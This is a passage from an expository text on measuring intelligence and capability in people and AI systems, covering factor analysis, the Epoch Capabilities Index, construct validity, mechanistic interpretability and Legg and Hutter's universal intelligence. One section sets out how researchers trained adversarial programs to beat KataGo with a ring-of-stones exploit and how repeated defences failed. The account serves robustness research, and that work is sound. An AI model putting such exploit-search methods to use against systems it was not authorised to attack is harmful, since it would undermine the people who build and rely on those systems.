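A good statistical fit is not enough to show that a latent variable exists, though researchers often take it as evidence of one. Suppose a hundred people each toss ten coins, and we score each head as a correct answer. Item response theory fits the results perfectly even though nobody has any ability at tossing heads, because the probability of a correct answer is always one half, as the theory predicts when every person's ability equals every coin's difficulty.

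A careful analyst would notice that the hundred people did not differ, but other cases are harder to detect. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof that five continuous traits can produce exactly the same averages and correlations as six distinct types of people. So psychologists who describe personality with five traits could not use these statistics to refute someone who believes in six types.

The best-known alternative to *g* came from the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916. Suppose that the mind contains a large number *n* of small, independent elements, such as facts, habits and mental steps. People differ in how well they have mastered each one, and being good at one says nothing about being good at another. Each test draws at random on half of the elements, and a person's score is the sum of the person's mastery of those elements. If mastery of each element has a variance of 1 (the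 variance is the square of the standard deviation), then:

- Each test draws on about *n*/2 elements, so its scores have a variance of *n*/2.
- Any element has a one in four chance of being in both of two given tests, so the tests share about *n*/4 elements. Because the other elements are independent, the covariance of the two tests (the part of their variation that they have in common) is *n*/4.
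- The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(*n*/2), so the correlation is (*n*/4)/(*n*/2) = 0.5.

This is about the average correlation that psychologists find between real tests, although Thomson's imaginary people have no general ability. More generally, if one test draws on a proportion *p* of the elements and another on a proportion *q*, they correlate at √*p* × √*q*, which is again a product of two numbers, one for each test, as in Spearman's theory. A factor analyst would report a general factor with a loading of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 on every test that uses half the elements, and the factor would account for half the variation in scores.

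One could still add up a person's mastery of all the elements and call the total "general ability". This total correlates at 0.71 with each test, just as the supposed factor does, and it would be a sensible way to choose between candidates for a job that needs a bit of everything. But like socioeconomic status, it sums up its elements without causing them, and raising it means teaching someone the elements one by one.

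### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that they borrowed equations ecologists use for species that benefit one another. In their model, each ability grows partly by itself and partly with help from other abilities. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason about a problem, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean.

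For just two abilities, vocabulary *x* and reasoning *y*, the growth of vocabulary over time is

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*) + *rxMy*/*K*.

Here *r* is the speed of growth, *K* is the level that vocabulary would reach alone, and *M* is the strength of the help it gets from reasoning. Vocabulary stops growing when *x* = *K* + *My*. If reasoning would reach a level *L* alone and gets the same amount of help, it stops at *y* = *L* + *Mx*. Solving these together gives

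*x* = (*K* + *ML*)/(1 − *M*²) and *y* = (*L* + *MK*)/(1 − *M*²).

Suppose *K* and *L* vary equally from person to person and are unrelated, so that nobody starts with a general advantage. The adult abilities still correlate at 2*M*/(1 + *M*²), because each depends on both *K* and *L*. For *M* = 0.25 the correlation is 0.47, again close to the average for real tests. With many abilities instead of two, mutual help makes all the correlations positive, and factor analysis yields a general factor.

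Researchers can distinguish mutualism from Spearman's theory by measuring how scores grow over time, but not from scores taken on a single day. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a model with a single general factor. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8, and showed by simulation that if a rival theory had been true, data of this kind would almost certainly have favoured it.

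These studies cover only two abilities, and abilities that help each other could amplify a general factor that also exists for other reasons. Still, the studies show that Spearman's correlations are poor evidence for a single cause. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical pattern, from "psychological *g*", a capacity that produces it. Thomson and van der Maas accept that the pattern exists but deny that there is such a capacity.

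### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known latent-variable measure of AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index compares systems released several years apart, which no single test can do because strong systems score nearly 100% on old benchmarks and weak systems score nearly zero on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this problem by linking tests through the systems that had taken more than one of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible system-benchmark pairs.

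The formula is the one from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, the expected score of system *m* on benchmark *b* is

σ(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for instance, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A system with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a system with an index of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A simple average of benchmark scores would treat these two gains as equal.

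Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability to 130 and GPT-5's to 150. It had to choose two values because the scores alone don't determine a zero or a unit. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving the slopes.

"Twice as capable" therefore has no meaning on this index. GPT-5 scores 150 on the published scale, 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. If Epoch subtracted 110 from every number, the scale would fit the data equally well, but GPT-5 would have 40, twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20. Comparing the odds of success doesn't give the phrase a single meaning either, because the odds depend on the benchmark. A gain of 10 points multiplies them by about 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

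Comparing differences is more reasonable. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares differences on the index and finds that academic papers typically test AI systems 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, or 1.32 times the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That ratio would stay the same if Epoch moved its anchors.

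These steps are equal only under Epoch's assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve. Stretching the upper half of the scale and reshaping the curves to match would make the steps unequal without changing any predicted score. The order of the systems would also stay the same, so it is the safest thing to read from the index. The psychologist Joel Michell has complained more broadly that psychologists assume the attributes they study are quantities without testing that assumption.

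Other data broadly support that order. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 745 AI agents on 30 benchmarks, and capability scores based on these results had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. Ho and colleagues found that Epoch's index also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, although METR measures something that looks quite different. Bridgman wanted this kind of agreement before two procedures could share a name.

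Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can really capture a system's capabilities, and say they used one for simplicity. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Greg Burnham of Epoch found that a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", accounted for much of the variation that the general dimension left unexplained. Systems that score high on it are good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

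The index also doesn't explain what happens inside an AI system, just as *g* doesn't explain how Einstein solved problems. "GPT-5 solved the problem because its capability is 150" would be an empty explanation, since 150 only places GPT-5 relative to other systems and benchmarks.

### General factors in language models

Epoch assumes a single dimension, whereas factor analysts check how many dimensions the scores support. Ilić and Gignac did the first large study of this kind. In March 2024 they downloaded the results of 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates until 591 remained, and analysed their scores on 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the average correlation between the tests was 0.73 and that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, well above the usual figure for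 people. Apart from the general factor, Ilić and Gignac found only one other, which combined knowledge and reading. They had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, as in theories of human ability.

Later studies found similar patterns in newer systems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for almost 70%, though up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

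Newer language models are better at almost everything, and this alone produces a general factor, so the factor doesn't show that models' abilities are more unified than people's. Suppose the average scores of each year's models on two tests are 20, 40, 60 and 80, with a standard deviation of 5 around each average, and that the two tests are unrelated among models from the same year. Across all four years, the tests will still correlate at about 0.95. Psychologists would get a similar result if they gave the same tests to toddlers, schoolchildren and adults and ignored their ages.

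Krakauer tried to address this by analysing periods separately. On four benchmarks, one dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. Krakauer suggests that general intelligence in AI is giving way to specialisation. However, the last period contains only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the largest of these must account for at least a third of the variation. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

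In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used more than 4,000 leaderboard entries to compare six possible structures for the latent variables. In the one they preferred, a model's success on a question depends on a general factor and on a separate factor for the benchmark that contains the question. Under all six structures, however, some pairs of questions remained more closely related than the latent variables could explain, which violates local independence. Some of the more flexible structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit was weak evidence that a benchmark's questions depend on an ability specific to that benchmark.

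The choice of structure also affects which models rank highest. Only one of the models in the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed there when Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, although the broad order changed much less. A claim that one leading system is more capable than another therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim that both are far ahead of older ones.

Researchers who add dimensions face a different difficulty, because the scores may not determine a single set of abilities. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits Epoch's index with four abilities instead of one, and predicts scores left out of the fitting much better than the one-dimensional version. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the same analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions: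 that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. The researchers chose names such as "Fluid Intelligence" and "Agentic Capabilities" last, after seeing which benchmarks were grouped together.

Benchmark totals may hide still more dimensions. Krsteski and colleagues cite research that found about five times as many dimensions by analysing individual tasks as by analysing totals. They also cite a finding that language models with identical overall accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of the questions. Models with the same score may therefore have different abilities.

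### Ability, size or training data

The general factor in language models could reflect a shared ability, but it could also reflect the models' size or training text. Size is the easiest of these to check because developers often publish a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. According to Kearns, size explained 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Hardy and colleagues found a strong and stable relation between size and the general factor after controlling for each model's contributor and tuning. Size had almost no effect on the part of the scores specific to the benchmarks for following instructions or difficult reasoning.

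Kearns argues that the dominant factor in the usual factor analysis of benchmark scores reflects an AI model's size rather than its ability. This matters for construct validity, because a mathematics benchmark should correlate more strongly with other mathematics benchmarks than with a history quiz. If all tests correlate strongly with one another, there is no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect scores, with some error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that estimate capabilities from size and scores without allowing for error.

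The general factor may still be more than size. A child's height depends largely on age, but height is still real, and it is what lets the child reach a shelf. Likewise, a larger network may be more able, and that ability may be what raises its scores. Kearns's own model has this form, though with several abilities instead of one. If size explains only a quarter of the general factor, as in Ilić and Gignac's sample, most of the differences between models on that factor must have other causes.

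Training data are an obvious candidate. Krakauer points out that developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text and work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Thomson's theory fits this situation better than it fitted people. If training teaches a model a vast number of separate facts and procedures, and each benchmark draws on some of them, then models with more or better training will do well on everything. The general factor would then measure how much a model has learned. Ilić and Gignac left this possibility open by writing of "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, which they take to involve solving problems that are new to the test-taker.

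*AGC-Bench* (2026) found a single creativity factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six domains. To check whether this factor was just general reasoning, the paper removed the part of each score that could be predicted from puzzles about patterns of letters, and the factor remained. But one set of puzzles measures reasoning imperfectly, so the adjusted scores still reflect some reasoning ability, and the factor could have survived this check even if it were nothing but general ability.

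AI researchers can do experiments on this question that psychologists cannot do on people. They could train several copies of one model, give each copy extra practice in a single skill, and see which other scores improve. If Thomson's theory is right, scores on another test should improve only to the extent that it uses the same facts and procedures as the practised skill. If mutualism is right, the practised skill should also help the copy learn unrelated skills faster in later training. If there is one general ability, practice that leaves it unchanged should raise only the scores on the practised skill. The factor studies compared finished models, whose size, training data and release date all varied together.

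## The mechanistic view: no valid measure without an account of the process

A shared ability, the size of the models and overlapping training data could each produce the same correlations between AI models' scores. Defenders of the mechanistic view conclude that researchers must find out how a system produces its answers before they can say what its scores measure. They may mean that how a system works is part of the definition of intelligence, that a test is valid only if the right process produces the scores, or that nobody can predict a system's results on new tasks without knowing how it works. One can hold any of these views without the others. A doctor, for example, might not care whether a diagnostic program is intelligent but still want to know how it reaches its diagnoses before trusting it with an unusual patient.

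### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. He was responding to the idea, derived from Alan Turing, that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a typed conversation as sensibly as a person. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so Block imagined programmers writing, in advance, a sensible reply for every point such a conversation could reach. The machine looks up the conversation so far and types the stored reply. It could discuss poetry or admit a mistake, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its answers was the programmers'.

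A common reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose a conversation lasts 30 exchanges and the human can choose among 1,000 remarks each time. The list would need 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ entries. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store ten billion entries. Any real machine that converses well for 30 exchanges must therefore work out many of its replies. Good conversation is thus some evidence about the process inside. It rules out a complete list, but not a mixture of stored phrases and shortcuts.

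Block answered that a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too. Defining gold as "shiny yellow metal" would be a mistake even in a country where gold was the only such metal. If intelligence meant only the ability to converse, Block's machine would be intelligent, whether or not anyone could build it.

Smaller tables of this kind exist. Chess programmers have worked out the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. A program that looks up its moves in these tables plays such endings perfectly. It is superhuman at them without doing any reasoning, but the tables are useless for a position with eight pieces.

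Block's argument is convincing about the ordinary meaning of "intelligent", but it has little effect on claims of superintelligence. Good and Bostrom defined superintelligence by what a machine can do, so a machine that surpassed every scientist by looking up answers would meet their definitions. Finding out what such a machine could achieve does not require deciding whether it deserves to be called intelligent.

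### What makes a test valid

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in a 1955 paper. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things. If a theory holds that reasoning ability rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence, then scores on a reasoning test should correlate with scores on working memory tests but not with scores on emotional intelligence tests. The more closely the actual correlations match the predicted ones, the better the evidence that the test measures reasoning.

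Half a century later, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler criterion. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. By this criterion, children's foot size does not measure their vocabulary, although the two are correlated. Borsboom and colleagues concluded that researchers should validate a test by studying the processes through which the attribute affects the scores, not the attribute's relations to other attributes.

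They also objected that psychologists' networks are too loose to identify anything. Whatever goes with good school grades and a large vocabulary could be intelligence, diligence or having educated parents.

The causal criterion explains the problem with testing a language model on a benchmark whose answers were in its training data. The model may have some mathematical ability, but if it recalls the answers, differences in that ability do not cause differences in the scores. Another model with more ability and less exposure to the answers could score lower.

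However, the criterion requires only that the right process exists, so a test could be valid for a century before psychologists learned how people solve its questions. Knowledge of the process matters for showing that the test is valid, but even then a full account may be unnecessary. For example, testers can check whether a model is recalling answers by writing new questions that require the same mathematics and seeing whether its score drops. They learn something about the cause of the scores without looking inside the model.

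Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's approach for large language models. Freiesleben thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. A strict follower of Borsboom might then say that nobody can measure reasoning in language models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because people use words like "reasoning" to describe and predict what models do, and the words can be useful for this even if no single thing inside the model corresponds to them.

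Under Freiesleben's proposal, researchers would write down the network before designing benchmarks. They could start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. They would test the narrow tasks, combine the results into a score for reasoning, and check whether this score correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. Researchers can easily give a language model hundreds of tests, whereas psychologists can give one person only a limited number, so the networks could be much richer than those Borsboom criticised.

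Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which conflicts with the theory developed for humans. Freiesleben acknowledges that this mismatch does not show whether the tests are bad or the theory is wrong for language models, but would suspect the tests first because benchmark design is still immature. A mechanistic account could help by showing whether the model stores intermediate results in anything like working memory. Another difficulty is that almost all benchmarks correlate strongly with each other, which leaves little evidence of separate abilities.

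### What a theory of capability has to state

Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that even a percentage score depends on assumptions about ability. Everyone knows that a capable program for detecting a rare disease should find the disease when it is present and not raise false alarms. But a general benchmark for language models mixes factual recall, language skills and several kinds of reasoning, so it is unclear which of these has improved when the score goes up.

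They ask evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean, whether the tasks share underlying skills, and which influences on the score they treat as noise. Where possible, evaluators should also check whether their conclusions hold under a different theory.

The usual practice of averaging the scores assumes that each score is a true level plus a random error. This is reasonable for people, whose slips mostly cancel out over many questions. Language models are sensitive to wording, settings and earlier text in the conversation, and these can push many answers in the same direction. With the effect of wording included, the score on question *i* is

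*φ*ᵢ = *θ*ᵢ + *s*(*x*ᵢ) + *e*ᵢ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's true level on the question, *s*(*x*ᵢ) is the effect of the wording *x*ᵢ, and *e*ᵢ is random error. A benchmark normally contains one wording of each question. If a model scores 70%, its true level could be 80% with a loss of 10 points from unfamiliar phrasing, or 60% with a gain of 10 points from familiar phrasing. To separate the two, testers need several wordings of each question and must assume that the effects of natural wordings average out to zero.

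Other theories describe ability as a set of skills, and they have to specify how the skills combine. Suppose a problem involves algebra and trial and error, and someone with the necessary skills solves it 90% of the time, while someone without them guesses correctly 20% of the time. A person who knows only algebra should succeed 20% of the time if the problem requires both skills, but 90% of the time if either is enough. The same success rate could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the person can do trial and error.

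Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the results of seven small open-source language models on eight tasks, using several wordings of each question. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and item response theory gave it a higher ability estimate on the word-category task because those questions were harder.

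The two theories based on skills disagreed more. The models did badly at recommending films, which the simpler theory could explain only by poor social reasoning. The more complex theory included world knowledge as a separate skill, so it attributed part of the poor results to the models' ignorance of films and gave much higher estimates of their social reasoning.

These are theories in the statistical sense, and none describes what happens inside a language model. They support the mechanist's case indirectly, because the scores did not show whether the models lacked social reasoning or knowledge of films. Someone who could trace how a model chose a film would know which it lacked. But a tester could also find out by asking the model some simple questions about the films, which is easier and needs no theory of the mechanism.

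### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what people know, from performance, which is what they manage to show on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that researchers who compare people with machines neglect this distinction. A machine that fails where a person succeeds may lack the ability, or something superficial may have prevented it from showing the ability.

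Firestone discussed a case in which part of an apparently deep difference between human and machine vision came from the test. Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but a program confidently labels them as, say, a school bus. The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "a meaningless pattern", as people could. People given a similar choice between labels picked the program's label more often than chance would predict.

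The distinction also applies to success, since a system can produce the right answers without the competence people would infer from them. Mechanists can argue that telling superficial obstacles from real limitations requires understanding how the system works. To some extent, though, experimenters can tell them apart by removing the obstacles one at a time, for instance by allowing more time or a wider choice of answers, and seeing whether the result changes.

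### The Go program and the ring of stones

The best-known example of high performance that hid a basic weakness is a program for the board game Go. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how its neural network would respond to any position. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

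The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when it examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary, which did not play well in any ordinary sense, got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

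*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to replicate. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone.

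Amateurs who play the adversary in the normal way beat it. This is a problem for any theory that represents each player's ability by a single number. If such numbers determined the odds of winning, as in item response theory, the adversary's odds against an amateur would equal its odds against KataGo multiplied by KataGo's odds against the amateur. The adversary's odds against KataGo were 973 to 27, or about 36 to 1. If KataGo's odds against an amateur are 999 to 1, the adversary should beat that amateur at odds of about 36,000 to 1, but it loses.

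KataGo was still superhuman against professionals who played normally, all of whom it could beat, but not against opponents who were allowed to use a computer to look for its weaknesses. Its earlier results were accurate, but it was wrong to conclude from them that no human could beat it.

### Defences against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small proportion of its practice games from positions with such rings. The new versions almost never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained the adversary further and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. They also found a strategy without a ring that leads KataGo to give away two stones pointlessly. It won 91% of games but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

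They then trained KataGo and the adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 90% of its games to a new one. It was harder to beat when it examined more positions, but it still lost 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The successful attacks were mostly new versions of the ring. To a human player, these versions differ only slightly and are all easy to avoid.

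Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defences increase the computing power needed for an attack but don't prevent attacks. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, so a faster way of finding attacks might allow a much better defence.

### Whether a theory would have predicted the failure

Wu proposed a mechanistic explanation for the weakness. In Go, a group of stones survives only while it has liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Such a network could naturally count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's own liberties along the way. This works for groups shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the total can keep circulating and include the same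 liberties several times, so a group about to die appears safe. Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when small changes broke the ring.

Someone who had known this in 2019 could have predicted the failure. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it, because large rings of the dangerous kind occur in fewer than one in a thousand games, by Wu's estimate. Even if KataGo had lost every such game, its win rate would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Many players had used KataGo for about three years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

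But nobody had Wu's explanation in advance, and it may be incomplete. A transformer, another kind of network, can combine information from distant points directly, so it might have avoided the problem, though Wu was unsure whether it would. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program to the level of top human players. A version of the adversary trained against this program won 78% of games. The researchers now suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program never plays an opponent with different blind spots.

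General theory did predict some weakness, because Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly and researchers knew that self-play can leave a program open to exploitation. They couldn't work out from this where to look, and they found the ring by training a program to search for a weakness. Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo only afterwards, and found that a few parts of the network's 26th layer responded very differently when a single stone completed a ring. Testing designed to make the system fail was thus more useful than any theory available at the time, and much more useful than more games of the usual kind.

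### A language model that adds with circles

Addition is one of the few skills for which researchers have worked out much of the method that language models use. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how three models add numbers below 100. The models represent each number by its approximate size and its position on several circles, on which a full turn is worth 2, 5, 10 or 100. They do not carry digits as children learn to do.

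Take 37 + 45. On the circle where a full turn is worth 10, 37 is at seven tenths of a turn and 45 at five tenths. Together they make twelve tenths, which is the same position as two tenths, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle where a full turn is worth 100, 37 hundredths and 45 hundredths of a turn make 82 hundredths, so the answer is 82. Trigonometry comes in because sines and cosines describe positions on a circle, and the formula

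cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

gives the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers.

Knowing this method does not change the model's score. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so a tester can try them all and measure the model's accuracy exactly. If the model gets more of them right than a child does, it is better at these sums, even though the child carries digits and the model uses circles. Most people would probably call the model's method addition.

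The mechanism helps explain the errors. One of the models, GPT-J, often gave answers that were off by exactly ten, as one would expect if its position was sometimes off by one turn on the circle on which a turn equals 10. But a child who forgets to carry makes the same mistake, so the errors alone would not have revealed the method.

Knowing the mechanism also helps a tester choose what to test next. The numbers 22 and 122 have the same position on the circles, so only the rough indication of size distinguishes them. A tester might therefore expect a model that relies on these circles to have more trouble with sums above 100, but would still have to check, because the model could use an additional method for larger numbers.

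### Predicting ability from the inside

In at least one case, knowledge of a mechanism has revealed an ability before the scores did. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For a long time, the network correctly answered the sums it had been trained on but failed on new ones. Then its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

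The researchers found that the finished network used sines and cosines. They then measured how much of this method was in place at earlier stages of training, and found that it had been developing gradually for a long time before the accuracy rose. Someone watching only the scores would have concluded that the network was making no progress on new sums.

This is the strongest kind of evidence for the mechanistic view, because the internal measure contained information about a future score that the current score did not. But the researchers knew what to measure only because they had already analysed the finished network, so they could not have used the method to predict an ability that no network yet had. The network was also far smaller than a commercial language model.

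Doing this for something like intelligence is much harder. Freiesleben notes that interpretability researchers have mostly explained narrow behaviours, such as recalling where a landmark is or adding numbers, and have had only fragmentary success with broader abilities. Nobody can yet inspect a language model's internals and predict how well it will reason about an unfamiliar legal case. If valid measurement required that, no current measurement of reasoning in AI would be valid.

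### The same demand applied to people

The main reply to the mechanistic view is that it would also rule out valid measurements of human reasoning. No one has a complete account of how people solve a logic puzzle, let alone of intelligence in general, yet schools grade mathematics exams and everybody accepts that Magnus Carlsen is better at chess than a beginner. This reply succeeds against the claim that every measurement needs a mechanistic theory.

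Mechanists can answer that comparisons between people rely on similarities in their brains and childhoods that AI systems lack. Because of these similarities, people's abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. Any professional-level Go player, for example, can see when a ring of stones is about to die. Nobody needs to test this, because long experience of human players has made it safe to assume. The same assumption failed for KataGo, which had learned to play differently.

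The reply is therefore weaker when someone predicts how a system will do on tasks unlike those in the test, as a company must when it decides whether a system is safe to release. Such a prediction needs support beyond the scores. For example, a driving examiner does not check whether a learner will mistake the moon for a traffic light, because people don't make that mistake, but someone has to check this for a self-driving car. A mechanistic theory would provide that support, but so could a long record of similar systems on similar tasks, or a determined search for failures that finds none.

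## Formal definitions that leave the mechanism open

Researchers who define intelligence formally agree with mechanists that a score means little without a theory behind it. But the theory they want specifies which problems count, how much each counts, and what it means to succeed, and leaves open how a mind solves them. Race officials similarly need to know the exact length of the course and when each runner finishes, but not how muscles work.

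### Universal intelligence

The best-known formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They began with ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and concluded that nearly all describe someone achieving a goal in a partly unfamiliar situation. To express this mathematically, they imagined an agent that chooses actions and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

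The universal intelligence of an agent *π*, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*).

- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. It can be a program or a person pressing keys.
- *μ* is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
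- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits.

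The environments cannot all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People who see the series 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, and the weights favour agents that do the same, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

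By this definition, Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It does extremely well at chess, but chess has a small weight because its description is fairly long. Deep Blue also fails in much simpler games. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and takes the action with the highest expected reward, has the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI exactly. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, and suggested that our brains may be so specialised for human senses that some learning programs would compare well with us.

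Because the formula does not depend on the agent's inner workings, Block's conversation machine would count as highly intelligent if its stored replies covered enough environments. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an enormous table. KataGo's weakness would also barely lower its score. An opponent that builds rings of stones is one more environment, and games against it have almost no weight because the opponent's neural network takes a long program to describe. An agent can have a very high Υ and still fail in a situation that matters a great deal to someone.

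Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter defend using a definition that can't be calculated by comparing intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, and nobody can check for every pattern. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing certain tests, someone could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define a concept as well as they can and then look for better tests of it, which is the opposite of operationalism. Legg and Veness later tried to turn the definition into a workable test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and they describe doing so as "not straightforward".

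### The choice of reference machine

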